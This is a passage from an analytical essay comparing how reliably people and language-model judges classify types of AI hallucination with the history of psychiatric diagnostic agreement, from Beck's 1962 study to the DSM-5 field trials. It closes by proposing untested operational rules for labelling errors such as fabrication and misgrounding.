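| Type | Chosen by both | Judge only | Person only | Neither | Kappa |
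|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | 33 | 9 | 16 | 167 | 0.656 |
| Procedural | 78 | 26 | 17 | 104 | 0.613 |
| Factual | 50 | 24 | 15 | 136 | 0.595 |
| Logical | 4 | 6 | 17 | 198 | 0.211 |
| Referential | 3 | 7 | 14 | 201 | 0.176 |

Logical and referential errors had the lowest kappas but the highest percentage agreement, about 90%, because the judge and the reviewers rarely used either type. The low kappas still reflect real disagreement, since the judge found referential errors in only three of the 17 runs where the reviewers found them. But the kappa estimates are rough because there were so few cases. Bland's approximate formula gives confidence intervals from slightly below zero to about 0.5 for both types.

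Kappa was 0.456 for whether a run contained any hallucination, lower than for three of the five types. The judge flagged 36 runs that the reviewers considered clean. The judge and the reviewers chose exactly the same set of types in 58.2% of the 141 runs where both found a hallucination.

The paper attributes the pattern to context. It argues that scope, procedural and factual errors can be recognised from local evidence alone, while logical and referential errors require reasoning across steps. But according to its own taxonomy, procedural and scope errors take the most context to recognise, including knowledge of the required workflow and each agent's role.

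Differences between the paper's definitions and the judge's are at least as likely an explanation. The paper defines a referential error as a reference to an entity, observation or earlier result that is missing from the run's history. The judge's instructions mention only entities, systems or tools that do not exist. In the paper's sample run, a tool that should have looked for anomalies in a chiller's water flow returned nothing, but the final agent reported that anomalies had been found. The paper labels this error both procedural and factual. It also fits the paper's definition of a referential error, because the agent relied on a result that never existed, but the judge's instructions don't clearly cover it. The two definitions of scope also differ, yet scope had the highest kappa, so differences in definition can't explain everything.

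The paper suggests that agreement on logical and referential errors is low because these errors are ambiguous, and two qualified people might reasonably disagree about them. But it gives no figure for agreement between two people on the same runs, so the judge might instead be bad at identifying these types. The paper also describes the human review as blind, but the reviewers' files included the judge's labels, with an instruction to ignore them at first. This may have inflated the higher kappas.

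### Models compared with each other

In *Measuring the Groundedness of Legal Question-Answering Systems* (2024), Trautmann, Ostapuk and colleagues at Thomson Reuters had GPT-4o introduce errors into correct legal answers by making small changes. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet then sorted the errors into six types, with no human labels for type. The two models chose exactly the same types in 29% of cases, but always had at least one type in common.

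The 29% largely reflects how many labels each model gave. GPT-4o usually chose one type per answer and Claude often chose several, so they could agree about the main error and still not match exactly. The rules apparently didn't make clear how many types to choose. The guaranteed overlap is not very impressive either, because factual inaccuracies made up 59 of the 92 errors in the paper's breakdown by type.

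The six definitions also overlap. "Misattributions" includes the claim that the phrase "separate but equal" came from *Brown v. Board of Education*, but that claim also fits "factual inaccuracies", defined as misrepresenting established facts, dates or details. The models used all six types, which Trautmann and colleagues say validates the scheme. But models that must choose from six labels will probably use each of them sometimes, even if the categories aren't useful.

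#### Coarser labels

In *InFi-Check*, Bai, Si and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do better with fewer categories. They planted errors in summaries of news and encyclopedia articles, using six types adapted from FRANK, and left some summaries unchanged. Because they knew which error they had planted, they could measure each model's accuracy instead of its agreement with an annotator. The table shows accuracy averaged over the labels, so rare types count as much as common ones. The first three models saw one worked example, while Bai and colleagues had trained the fourth on 15,660 examples made by the same method.

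| Model | Seven labels | Four labels | Error or no error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 81.8% | 90.0% |
| o3 | 60.8% | 74.1% | 87.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 59.2% | 70.9% | 89.0% |
| InFi-Checker-Qwen | 92.3% | 95.0% | 93.5% |

The models answered only once, with seven labels, and the researchers merged the labels afterwards. The improvement for the first three models shows that many of their mistakes were confusions between types of error.

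Merging error types helps only if annotators confuse the types being merged. DeepSeek-V3.2 labelled 38 of the 64 coreference errors as entity errors. Bai and colleagues had created these coreference errors by swapping pronouns, or by combining two sentences so that one person seemed to have done what another did. Either change can leave a sentence about the wrong person, so "entity error" is a natural choice. But the four-label version puts entity errors under "semantic" and coreference errors under "discourse", so these answers still counted as wrong, and DeepSeek's accuracy on discourse errors was only 15%. This mistake was systematic, although Bai and colleagues describe the untrained models' mistakes as scattered.

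GPT-5 scored 46%, lower than GPT-4o, and reported errors in more than half of the unchanged summaries, so a newer model doesn't necessarily apply a scheme better. The trained model's 92.3% suggests that the others struggled partly because they didn't know the researchers' conventions, but the trained model may also have learned to recognise how its makers plant errors. Its accuracy by type was only 39% on FRANK, whose errors were not planted. That figure is somewhat too low because many FRANK items have several correct labels and the model usually gives one.

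FRANK's labels are also an uncertain answer key. Bai and colleagues say that annotators using the taxonomy had high agreement, although FRANK's kappa for error type was 0.39. Their main test on FRANK treated all error types as one category, which avoids the problem but no longer tests whether the type of error is identified correctly.

### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

Language models are cheap enough to run that researchers can use several as a panel. *CCNU at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025), for example, describes a Mu-SHROOM entry that gave several models different roles to imitate a group of crowd workers. Agreement between models is not equivalent to agreement between independent people, because models often have similar training data and methods and may make the same mistakes.

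Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this on questions where judges had to choose the better of two answers. They made ten judges by giving each of five openly available models two different prompts. The average correlation between the errors of any two judges was 0.21. For n judges with average error correlation ρ, the equivalent number of independent judges is:

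n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Even when all ten judges agreed, they provided only as much evidence as about 3.5 independent judges (10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21)).

More accurate judges had more correlated errors. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right 91 to 93% of the time. But the correlation between their errors was 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

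*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that errors are more correlated among more accurate models, and among models that share a developer or base architecture. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies were about as correlated as those from one company, so using models from different companies may not help much. Combining leading models with weaker ones gave more independent evidence, but the three leading models alone had the most accurate majority vote. These results are for preferences between answers, and the correlation could be higher or lower for error types.

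Human annotators share errors too. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), people chose one of four labels for each sentence. After two rounds of training, they were right about 77% of the time individually and 89% of the time when two of them agreed. If their mistakes had been independent, the agreed labels should have been right at least 92% of the time, even if every mistake had been the same wrong label, so some sentences probably misled both people.

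Models can also agree because they share an interpretation that people don't. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with a different kind of automated judge, and the two kinds agreed with each other more than with the human labels. The paper suggests possible reasons including overly literal reading, unwritten conventions and similar training, but its data can't distinguish between them. Something similar could happen with error types. If two models were asked whether *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds* supports Lexis+ AI's claim about abortion law, both might say yes because the opinion describes the old standard. Lawyers who treat an overruled rule as inapplicable would label the answer misgrounded.

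*Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) had three small models label the treatment advice in medical answers, and kappa between pairs of them averaged only 0.118. Disagreement like this shows that results depend on the choice of judge, but agreement between models is harder to interpret.

According to *JABER* (2026), a method for checking existing labels, judges may agree because the label is correct or because they share a bias. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate how accurate the judges are and which mistakes they share. Anyone with the source text can provide a trusted answer for the RAGTruth example about passengers and crew, but for the sentence about Marie Curie, someone first has to decide whether the definitions should give priority to correcting the prize or the date.

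## How psychiatry tried to raise diagnostic agreement

Psychiatrists had a similar problem. They diagnosed patients by what they saw and heard, usually without a laboratory test to settle disputes, and two psychiatrists often gave the same patient different diagnoses. To reduce these disagreements, they began writing operational criteria in the early 1970s, which are explicit rules about which observations a diagnosis requires and which exclude it. Agreement rose in some studies, but interviews, training and the choice of patients changed at about the same time, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the criteria.

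### Disagreement before explicit criteria

In *Reliability of Psychiatric Diagnoses*, Beck, Ward and colleagues (1962) had pairs of psychiatrists independently examine 153 patients and diagnose them from the standard list of disorders. The two psychiatrists chose the same specific diagnosis for 54% of the patients. When both said they were certain, they agreed 81% of the time, so much of the disagreement was about patients whose diagnosis at least one of them was unsure of.

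When both psychiatrists also named a second choice, they had at least one diagnosis in common in 82% of cases. This is a lenient measure, but it suggests that they often considered the same diagnoses and ranked them differently. They also rated the depth of each patient's depression on a four-point scale, and their ratings were within one point of each other 99% of the time. That result is good but less remarkable than it looks, because two people choosing points at random would be that close 62.5% of the time.

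Other studies from the period found similar results. In one listed in *The Reliability of Psychiatric Diagnosis Revisited* (Aboraya, Rankin and colleagues, 2006), a second opinion matched the first 57% of the time. In another, agreement on 90 outpatients was 63%. In a third, pairs of psychiatrists agreed on the specific subtype for only half of 426 state hospital patients.

Beck's team also tried to find out why psychiatrists disagreed. In a companion study of 40 cases, led by Clyde Ward, one psychiatrist interviewed the patient, a second did so a few minutes later, and the two then met to work out why they had disagreed. They attributed 62.5% of the disagreements to inadequate diagnostic categories, 32.5% to the clinicians and 5% to changes in what the patient said or did. If these are percentages of the 40 cases, they correspond to 25, 13 and 2 cases.

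This result became a strong argument for rewriting the categories, but the psychiatrists were explaining their own disagreements, and it is easier to blame a manual than to admit a mistake. A 2007 poll had nearly the opposite result. Aboraya asked readers of a psychiatry journal why diagnoses were unreliable, and 28 replied. Of the reasons they gave, 63.5% concerned clinicians and only 14.9% concerned the categories. Aboraya thinks this is because newer manuals had largely fixed the categories. However, the answers were sorted under 15 headings for clinicians and only one for the categories, which may explain some of the difference.

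Psychiatrists' diagnoses could also differ by country. Hospitals in New York diagnosed schizophrenia far more often than hospitals in London, which diagnosed more manic-depressive illness. The US–UK Diagnostic Project investigated whether the patients themselves differed. *The Evolution of the Classification of Psychiatric Disorders* (Surís, Holliday and North, 2016) explains that the project's researchers used partly standardised interviews, ratings of videotapes and case records, and traced the large discrepancies to inconsistent diagnostic methods. Many of the New York patients diagnosed with schizophrenia would have been diagnosed with manic-depressive illness in London.

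Two New York psychiatrists could therefore have agreed on almost every patient and still disagreed with their London colleagues. Similarly, members of one research team may agree on labels that outsiders with the same instructions would not choose.

In *A Re-analysis of the Reliability of Psychiatric Diagnosis* (1974), the psychiatrist Robert Spitzer and the statistician Joseph Fleiss reanalysed six earlier studies to correct for chance agreement. *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century* (Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues, 2026) gives the resulting kappas as 0.57 for schizophrenia, 0.45 for anxiety and 0.41 for mood disorders. Spitzer and Fleiss considered only values above 0.7 satisfactory, and just three categories qualified: intellectual disability, organic brain syndrome (mental symptoms from physical damage or disease) and alcoholism. They also treated reliability as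 a precondition for validity.

### From the Feighner criteria to DSM-III

The American Psychiatric Association published its *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual* (DSM) in 1952 and revised it in 1968. Both editions described disorders briefly and in general terms, so each psychiatrist had to decide how closely a patient needed to fit the description.

In 1972, John Feighner and colleagues at Washington University in St Louis published explicit criteria for 15 conditions. They based the criteria on symptoms and the course of an illness and avoided theories about its cause, which psychiatrists disputed. They also allowed a diagnosis of "undiagnosed psychiatric illness" for patients who fitted none of the others. The St Louis group found that this applied to as many as a third of its cases. An option like this can raise agreement on the named disorders by keeping unclear cases out of them. The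 rise from 54% to 81% in Beck and colleagues' study shows how much easier clear cases can be to agree on.

Spitzer, Jean Endicott and Eli Robins then expanded the Feighner criteria into the Research Diagnostic Criteria, which covered 25 categories. They distributed a version in 1975 and in 1978 published a journal article on the criteria and their reliability. *More on Pseudoscience in Science and the Case for Psychiatric Diagnosis* (Spitzer, 1976) gives the criteria for schizophrenia, which have three parts that a patient must all meet.

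**A. Symptoms.** A definite diagnosis requires at least two of these eight symptoms, and a probable diagnosis requires one:

1. The patient believes that other people can hear their thoughts, or that something is putting thoughts into their mind or taking them out.
2. The patient has delusions of being controlled, other bizarre delusions or several different delusions, for any length of time.
3. The patient has another kind of delusion for at least a week, unless it is about persecution or jealousy.
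4. The patient has any delusion together with any hallucination for at least a week.
5. The patient hears a voice commenting continuously on what they do or think, or hears voices talking to each other.
6. The patient hears a voice speaking to them, and what it says is not related to depression or elation.
7. The patient has hallucinations throughout the day for several days, or on and off for at least a month.
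8. The patient shows definite signs of disordered thinking, as the manual defines it.

**B. Duration.** The illness has lasted at least two weeks.

**C. Exclusion.** The patient has not met the criteria for mania or depression to such a degree that either was a prominent part of the illness.

The exclusion addresses the kind of disagreement that the US–UK project found. If psychiatrists in New York and London both see prominent mania and hallucinations in the same patient, they can no longer choose between schizophrenia and manic-depressive illness according to local habit. But they still have to judge whether a delusion is bizarre or mania is prominent, so the manual also defines many of the symptoms.

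In 1973, the psychologist David Rosenhan reported that eight people without mental illness had gained admission to 12 psychiatric hospitals by saying they heard voices, which said words such as "empty", "hollow" and "thud". Nearly all were diagnosed with schizophrenia. According to Spitzer, the Research Diagnostic Criteria would have made this "probable" schizophrenia. The voices counted as the sixth symptom and had supposedly lasted three weeks, which was long enough for the diagnosis. The seventh symptom did not apply because the pretenders said they didn't know how often they heard the voices. Two psychiatrists who followed the criteria would therefore have agreed on a diagnosis, even though the person had made up the illness.

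Two psychiatrists using the same criteria may still reach different diagnoses if only one of them asks about past mania. Structured interviews helped with this problem by setting out the questions, so that both psychiatrists covered the same symptoms. Researchers developed several during the 1970s and later, including the Structured Clinical Interview for DSM.

Spitzer also led the work on the third edition of the manual, DSM-III, which came out in 1980 and brought explicit criteria into ordinary American psychiatry. It ranked disorders too, so if a patient met the criteria for both schizophrenia and an anxiety disorder, for example, the psychiatrist diagnosed only schizophrenia.

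### Five sources of disagreement

Spitzer, Endicott and Robins (1975) argued for putting explicit criteria in DSM-III because they thought differences in criteria caused more disagreement than anything else. Their argument depended on separating several sources of disagreement, which psychiatrists call variance. *Diagnostic Stability of Psychiatric Disorders in Re-Admitted Psychiatric Patients in Kerman, Iran* lists the five usual sources. The examples in the table are invented.

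| Source | What differs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subject variance | The patient's condition | The patient is intoxicated at the first examination and sober at the second |
| Occasion variance | The episode of illness | One psychiatrist sees the patient during mania and the other during depression |
| Information variance | What each clinician has learned | Only one psychiatrist speaks to the patient's family |
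| Observation variance | How clinicians interpret the same sign | One hears a rambling answer as disordered thinking and the other as nervousness |
| Criterion variance | The rules for turning observations into a diagnosis | One accepts a single hallucination as enough for schizophrenia and the other requires two symptoms |

Explicit criteria mainly reduce criterion variance, definitions of individual symptoms can reduce observation variance, and structured interviews can reduce information variance. None of these can do much to reduce disagreement that arises because the patient changed between two examinations.

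Annotators of model errors don't have the first two problems, because a saved answer stays the same, but they can have the other three. For example, only an annotator who opened the cited opinion could see what was wrong with Westlaw's answer about Second Life. If someone who had read only the answer labelled it differently, the cause would be information variance, and a better definition of misgrounding would not help.

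### Criteria or shared information

Spitzer reported in 1976 that an earlier version of the Research Diagnostic Criteria had produced a kappa of 0.88 for schizophrenia in 68 inpatients at the New York State Psychiatric Institute, compared with 0.57 in the older studies. He concluded that specific criteria could greatly increase reliability. But the studies also differed in their patients, hospitals and psychiatrists, and Spitzer worked at the institute and helped to develop the criteria there.

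Boberg and colleagues collected kappas from several later studies, and the improvement is less consistent there:

| Diagnosis | Spitzer and Fleiss's reanalysis, 1974 | Helzer and colleagues, 1977 | DSM-III field trials | DSM-5 field trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| Mania or bipolar I disorder | 0.41 for all mood disorders | 0.82 | 0.83 for all mood disorders | 0.56 |
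| Depression | Included above | 0.55 | Included above | 0.28 |
| Anxiety | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.20 for generalised anxiety disorder |

Before DSM-III, the psychiatrist John Helzer and colleagues tested whether two structured interviews of the same patient, using explicit criteria, gave the same diagnosis. Kappa was high for mania and anxiety, but for schizophrenia it was 0.58, almost the same as in the studies without explicit criteria. This suggests that explicit criteria alone were not enough to produce Spitzer's 0.88.

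How psychiatrists conduct a reliability study can also change the result. In a joint interview, one clinician questions the patient while another watches, then both make a diagnosis. This removes information variance almost completely, because both hear the same answers. But the observer can also guess from the questions what the interviewer suspects, so the two diagnoses are not fully independent. In separate interviews, each clinician decides what to ask, and the patient may answer differently the second time.

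*The Italian ICD-11 field trial* tested the latest edition of the World Health Organization's *International Classification of Diseases* (ICD) with joint ratings, in which a second clinician sat in on the first one's interview. Kappa was 0.85 for schizophrenia and 0.79 for schizoaffective disorder, which combines symptoms of schizophrenia and a mood disorder. In the trials for DSM-5, the 2013 edition of the American manual, clinicians interviewed patients separately, and the corresponding kappas were 0.46 and 0.50. The manuals and patients also differed, so the interview method can't explain the whole gap. But joint ratings avoided a source of disagreement that affects ordinary practice, where psychiatrists seldom share an interview.

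Differences in information can still cause most disagreements when everyone uses the same criteria. *Psychometric Properties of the Diagnostic Interview for Sexual Dysfunctions in Women* attributes 73.2% of mismatched diagnoses under DSM-5, and 92.2% under ICD-11, to differences in what the participants reported. Some symptoms may have changed between interviews, so part of this could be subject variance. The study also covers a small group of disorders, and the percentages apply only to the disagreements that remained under shared criteria. They are consistent with the criteria having already removed many other disagreements, but can't show how many.

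The meta-analysis *Inter-Rater Reliability between Structured and Non-Structured Interviews Is Fair* compared diagnoses of schizophrenia and bipolar disorder from the two kinds of interview and found only fair agreement. One explanation in the paper is that the interviews bring out different information, even when clinicians apply the same criteria. A structured interview ensures that clinicians ask about every listed symptom, while a non-structured interview lets them follow up on something unexpected.

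Explicit criteria therefore probably raised agreement, especially where national or local habits had differed, but the comparison between 0.57 and 0.88 exaggerates their effect. The strongest improvements came when psychiatrists had both better criteria and more similar information, and none of these comparisons changed only the criteria. A study could isolate their effect by giving the same recorded interviews to two randomly chosen groups of psychiatrists and asking only one group to use the criteria.

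### The DSM-5 field trials

The field trials for DSM-5 tested criteria under much less favourable conditions than many earlier studies. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (Regier, Narrow and colleagues, 2013) describes trials at 11 academic centres. Two randomly assigned clinicians interviewed each patient on separate occasions, without knowing any previous diagnosis. They used their normal interview methods, then recorded on a computerised checklist which criteria the patient met. The researchers did not exclude patients with several disorders or unclear symptoms.

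They obtained reasonably precise kappas for 23 diagnoses, 15 in adults and eight in children and adolescents:

| Kappa | Researchers' label | Number of diagnoses | Examples in adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60–0.79 | Very good | 5 | Major neurocognitive disorder (0.78), post-traumatic stress disorder (0.67) |
| 0.40–0.59 | Good | 9 | Bipolar I disorder (0.56), schizophrenia (0.46) |
| 0.20–0.39 | Questionable | 6 | Major depressive disorder (0.28), generalised anxiety disorder (0.20) |
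| Below 0.20 | Unacceptable | 3 | Mixed anxiety-depressive disorder (about 0) |

The result for major depression attracted particular attention because it is such a common diagnosis. Its confidence interval ran from 0.20 to 0.35, so the low value was not just due to a small sample. If two clinicians diagnose a disorder equally often, in a share p of patients, the chance that the second will confirm a diagnosis by the first is:

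p + κ(1 − p)

Clinicians at the Houston centre diagnosed major depression in 36% of patients, with a kappa of 0.25. A second clinician would therefore have confirmed about 52% of the first one's diagnoses, compared with 36% by chance.

*The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, an editorial published with the results, explains kappa with an example that appears to be wrong. It states that kappa is 0.46 if 10% of a clinic's patients have an illness and two colleagues agree on its diagnosis 85% of the time. If 85% means overall agreement, kappa would be only about 0.17, because the colleagues would agree on 82% of patients by chance. A kappa of 0.46 would require agreement on about 90% of patients, and a second clinician would then confirm about half of the first one's diagnoses of the illness.

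#### Same criteria, different results

The criteria for major depression had not changed since the previous edition, DSM-IV, so new wording can't explain the low kappa. The DSM-IV trials had used carefully selected patients, highly trained clinicians and structured research interviews, and in many of their reliability tests two clinicians rated the same videotape. For these reasons, Regier and colleagues expected lower agreement in the DSM-5 trials.

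Agreement also varied widely between centres that used the same criteria. Kappa for bipolar I disorder was 0.73 at the Mayo Clinic and 0.27 at the University of Texas at San Antonio. Chance is an unlikely explanation because the confidence intervals don't overlap, and prevalence can't explain the gap because clinicians diagnosed the disorder in about a quarter of patients at each centre. Kappa for borderline personality disorder was 0.75 at a centre in Toronto and 0.34 at one in Houston. The clinicians, the other patients at each centre or the way people conducted the interviews must have mattered too.

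Clinicians also disagreed about patients with symptoms of several disorders. Regier and colleagues give the example of a patient with symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), depression, anxiety and alcohol problems. One clinician diagnoses all four disorders, while another decides that PTSD explains all the symptoms, so they agree only about PTSD. This matches the results from Houston, where kappa was 0.69 for PTSD, 0.40 for alcohol use disorder and 0.25 for major depression.

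DSM-III's ranking of disorders had prevented many of these disagreements. Later editions dropped much of it because a large survey of the general population showed that it discarded useful clinical information. A patient with both schizophrenia and panic attacks may need help with both. The ranking may have raised DSM-III's kappas, but it also left out disorders that patients had.

The editorial adds that "major depressive disorder" covers a wide range of people, from severely disabled patients to many who never seek treatment, and that anxiety often accompanies it. A separate diagnosis of mixed anxiety and depression was proposed for DSM-5 to deal with this overlap, but clinicians could not reliably tell it apart from depression or generalised anxiety, and kappa was about zero. Adding a category for cases that fall between two existing ones can give people two more distinctions to disagree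 about.

#### The dispute over acceptable kappas

Before the results came out, the statistician Helena Kraemer and others involved in the DSM-5 trials proposed lower standards than psychiatrists had used in the 1970s. They considered a kappa between 0.4 and 0.6 a realistic goal and one between 0.2 and 0.4 acceptable. They thought values above 0.8 would be almost a miracle. For comparison, they cited kappas from other areas of medicine where doctors examined the same patients twice: 0.36 to 0.60 for judging anaemia from the inside of the eyelid, 0.39 to 0.43 for skin infections in children, and 0.07 to 0.26 for pelvic examinations.

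Regier and colleagues also defend the trials by arguing that research on ordinary patients gives a better idea of reliability in clinics than research on patients with one clear disorder. They criticise the precision of the DSM-III trials, in which many diagnoses had fewer than six patients and the researchers gave no confidence intervals. A high kappa from so few patients might have been much lower in a larger sample.

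Spitzer objected that the proposed standards were too low. Researchers had usually regarded kappas below 0.4 as poor, and the researchers in the skin infection study had called their own result poor. The DSM-III trials also seemed to show that psychiatrists could do better. Clinicians in those trials used ordinary interviews, and overall kappa for the main psychiatric disorders was 0.66 when two clinicians interviewed each patient separately.

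This last point is the strongest part of Spitzer's objection because it counters the argument that separate interviews explain the lower DSM-5 results. About a third of the patients in the DSM-III trials had joint interviews, but they are not included in the 0.66 figure. Regier and colleagues acknowledge that both sets of trials tried to recruit representative patients and used normal clinical interviews.

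Even so, 0.66 is not directly comparable with 0.28. The DSM-III figure measures agreement on broad classes of disorder, so two clinicians agreed if one diagnosed depression and the other bipolar disorder, because both are mood disorders. The DSM-5 trials counted that as a disagreement about both diagnoses. DSM-III's ranking also gave clinicians fewer additional diagnoses to disagree about. These differences could explain much of the gap, though nobody has shown that they explain all of it.

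Spitzer was right about the labels, because in 1974 he and Fleiss had called a kappa of 0.57 for schizophrenia no better than fair, while the DSM-5 trials called 0.46 "good". Poor agreement among other doctors may show that psychiatry is no worse than some parts of medicine, but it doesn't make a diagnosis more useful to a patient who would have a roughly even chance of not being given it again at a second appointment. Regier and colleagues themselves suggest that one assessment may not be enough for some diagnoses with kappas between 0.20 and 0.59.

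### Diagnosis in ordinary clinics

Psychiatrists in ordinary practice may not follow the criteria closely. In the survey *Attitudes of mental health clinicians toward perceived inaccuracy of a schizophrenia diagnosis*, more than half of the clinicians reported diagnosing schizophrenia in patients who did not meet the DSM criteria. About half also reported disagreements over patients who did meet them. Many were experienced and taught or supervised others, so inexperience is unlikely to be the main reason.

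Evidence on agreement in everyday practice is limited. Aboraya and colleagues concluded in 2006 that reliability had improved in research but was still poor among practising clinicians. The psychiatrist Michael First replied in print the next year that there was too little evidence to judge. *Variability in clinical diagnoses during the ICD-8 and ICD-10 era* (Nordgaard, Jessen and colleagues, 2016) also questioned the common assumption that criteria had made everyday diagnosis more consistent.

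*Intra-rater Kappa Accuracy of Prototype and ICD-10 Operational Criteria-Based Diagnoses* (Rocha Neto, Sinem and colleagues, 2022) tested what happens when doctors check the criteria after making a diagnosis in their usual way. Trainee psychiatrists at a clinic in Rio de Janeiro normally compared each patient with a prototype, a mental picture of a typical case. Three of the 30 trainees invited took part, and they checked the diagnoses of 146 of their own patients against the ICD-10 criteria.

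Rocha Neto and colleagues grouped the diagnoses into eight broad classes and found a kappa of 0.77 between the original and revised diagnoses. Kappa was 0.91 for schizophrenia and related disorders but only 0.58 for personality disorders. The researchers conclude that the criteria changed few diagnoses and that clinicians don't need to use them as a checklist.

This conclusion seems too strong. In the study's table, 27 of the 144 patients analysed (19%) moved from one broad class to another, and two more met no ICD-10 criteria. The true effect might be larger, because doctors may be reluctant to overturn diagnoses they have used for more than a year. The trainees had also studied the criteria, so their mental pictures probably already included many of the rules.

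The study measures whether doctors agree with themselves, not whether two doctors agree with each other. If two trainees had different ideas of personality disorder, each could confirm all of their own diagnoses and still disagree with the other. Rocha Neto and colleagues recognise that criteria may have an important effect on agreement between doctors, and that they did not measure this effect.

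#### A survey of doctors in 19 countries

Boberg and colleagues' 2026 survey provides the best recent evidence on how doctors apply diagnostic categories to identical information. It included 1,038 doctors working in adult psychiatry in Europe and South America. Each received two of nine written cases at random and chose a diagnosis for each from a list of 30 in ICD-10. Everyone who received a case read the same description, so disagreement could not come from different interview questions or a change in the patient.

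Krippendorff's alpha was 0.48, and two doctors who read the same case agreed about 55% of the time. The researchers had merged closely related diagnoses, so agreement on exact diagnoses would have been lower. The 55% is almost the same as the 54% Beck and colleagues reported in 1962, but this is partly a coincidence, because Beck's psychiatrists interviewed patients, while the 2026 survey used written cases and deliberately included several difficult ones.

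Agreement depended heavily on the case. In one case, 94% of doctors diagnosed bipolar disorder, and in another, 92% diagnosed obsessive-compulsive disorder. But in a case the researchers wrote to meet the criteria for schizophrenia, 41% chose obsessive-compulsive disorder and 37% schizophrenia. In a second schizophrenia case, 45% chose a personality disorder and 43% schizophrenia.

The published percentages imply that two randomly chosen doctors would agree, on average, about 72% of the time on the five cases outside the schizophrenia spectrum and about 32% of the time on the four within it. But including three schizophrenia cases instead of one explains only a small part of the low overall agreement. With one, average agreement would have been about 60% instead of 54%, and alpha about 0.55 instead of 0.48.

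Boberg and colleagues found that agreement did not differ significantly between psychiatrists (alpha 0.50), trainees (0.45) and other doctors (0.45), or between doctors with more and fewer years of practice. The disagreements followed a pattern in which doctors seemed to concentrate on the most noticeable symptoms, such as obsessions, and give too little weight to signs of psychosis. ICD-10 ranks some disorders above others, and under that ranking the psychotic symptoms should have decided the diagnosis, but many doctors apparently didn't apply it.

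Boberg and colleagues suggest that improving the criteria may not be enough to produce high agreement, and that agreement of 0.48 may be close to an upper limit because doctors in real clinics don't all receive the same information. But they did not tell the doctors to check the ICD-10 criteria, so the survey measures how doctors normally make diagnoses, not how well they would agree if they followed the criteria. For the case that split doctors between schizophrenia and obsessive-compulsive disorder, ICD-10 already had a rule for which diagnosis takes priority, so getting doctors to use it might have helped more than new wording.

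## Writing operational criteria for model errors

A saved answer stays the same for every annotator, but the evidence they judge it against can differ. Explicit criteria like those that psychiatrists adopted are therefore likely to help most if everyone also works from the same evidence. Without such precautions, each of the five sources of diagnostic disagreement has a counterpart in annotation:

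| Source in psychiatry | Counterpart in annotation | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Subject variance | An annotator repeats the question and gets a different answer | Label only a saved copy of the answer |
| Occasion variance | A fact or a web page changes between two annotators' searches | Fix the date and save the pages |
| Information variance | Only one annotator opens the cited source or has the retrieved passages | Give everyone the same evidence |
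| Observation variance | Annotators read a sentence differently or divide it into different claims | Divide the answer into claims beforehand and supply examples of hard readings |
| Criterion variance | One annotator counts a true but unsupported detail as an error and another doesn't | Write rules for each label |

Repeating the question is risky with commercial tools. Magesh and colleagues noticed that Lexis+ AI's responses changed during their study, and they point out that the same question can also produce different answers on different runs.

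Annotators running different searches is probably a more common problem. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of 2,044 sentences from summaries, for which annotators saved the web pages they used, so anyone who disputes a label can open the same page. Valjakka and colleagues also let their annotators consult outside sources but did not log how often this happened, so it is hard to know how much disagreement came from different evidence.

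Even dividing an answer into claims is difficult. For *Dissecting Atomic Facts* (2025), Schmidt, Keim and Dennig wrote detailed guidelines for breaking German administrative documents into single facts and revised them several times. Agreement still varied widely, partly because people treated conditions and conjunctions differently. "The dog was brown and very tall", for example, could be one fact or two. Only three documents had two human annotators, so the study can't show how common the problem is. Still, it seems safer to have one person divide each answer into claims and everyone label the same list.

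### Rules for the four categories

The rules below are examples of possible operational criteria for fabrication, misgrounding, context misreading and outdated fact. They don't come from a published scheme, and nobody has tested them.

1. Divide the answer into claims that could each be true or false alone, and give every annotator the same list.
2. Record the date of the answer, list the permitted sources and save a copy of each.
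3. Does everything that the claim names or cites exist, down to the paragraph or page? If not, record fabrication.
4. If the claim cites a source that exists, does that source support it? If not, record misgrounding.
5. If the model had a text to work from, does the claim contradict that text or credit it with something it doesn't contain? If so, record context misreading.
6. If the claim was false on the date of the answer, was it true earlier? If so, record an outdated fact.
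7. Record every label that applies. If the claim is false and no label applies, record "other error".
8. Answer each question with "yes", "no", "does not apply" or "cannot be determined". For the last of these, write down what evidence is missing.

Rule 3 covers only things that the claim names or cites, because otherwise almost every false statement could count as fabrication. If a model gives the wrong birth year for someone, an annotator could argue that a birth in that year "never happened". Under these rules, a wrong year that the model gave from memory, without a citation, is an "other error".

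The closest published equivalent is probably the decision tree that Ding and colleagues used. Annotators decide in turn whether a sentence states a fact, whether the document supports it, and whether the document and outside knowledge together support it. The annotation software rejects a final label that conflicts with these intermediate answers. Let D be the document, E outside knowledge and s the sentence. Two of the definitions are:

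- Out-Dependent: D ⊭ s, but E ∪ D ⊨ s.
- Fabricated: D ⊭ s, D ⊭ ¬s, and E ∪ D ⊭ s.

In one example, the document says that the golfer Jack Nicklaus collected his sixth green jacket in 1986, and the summary says that he won the Masters Tournament six times. Only a reader who knows that Masters winners receive a green jacket can tell that these match. The summary sentence is therefore Out-Dependent, and annotators don't have to guess how much golf an ordinary reader knows. About 9% of the sentences in the benchmark were Out-Dependent. The benchmark's "Fabricated" category is broader than fabrication in rule 3, since it includes any addition that neither the document nor outside knowledge supports.

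### The missing paragraph in Rule 4007

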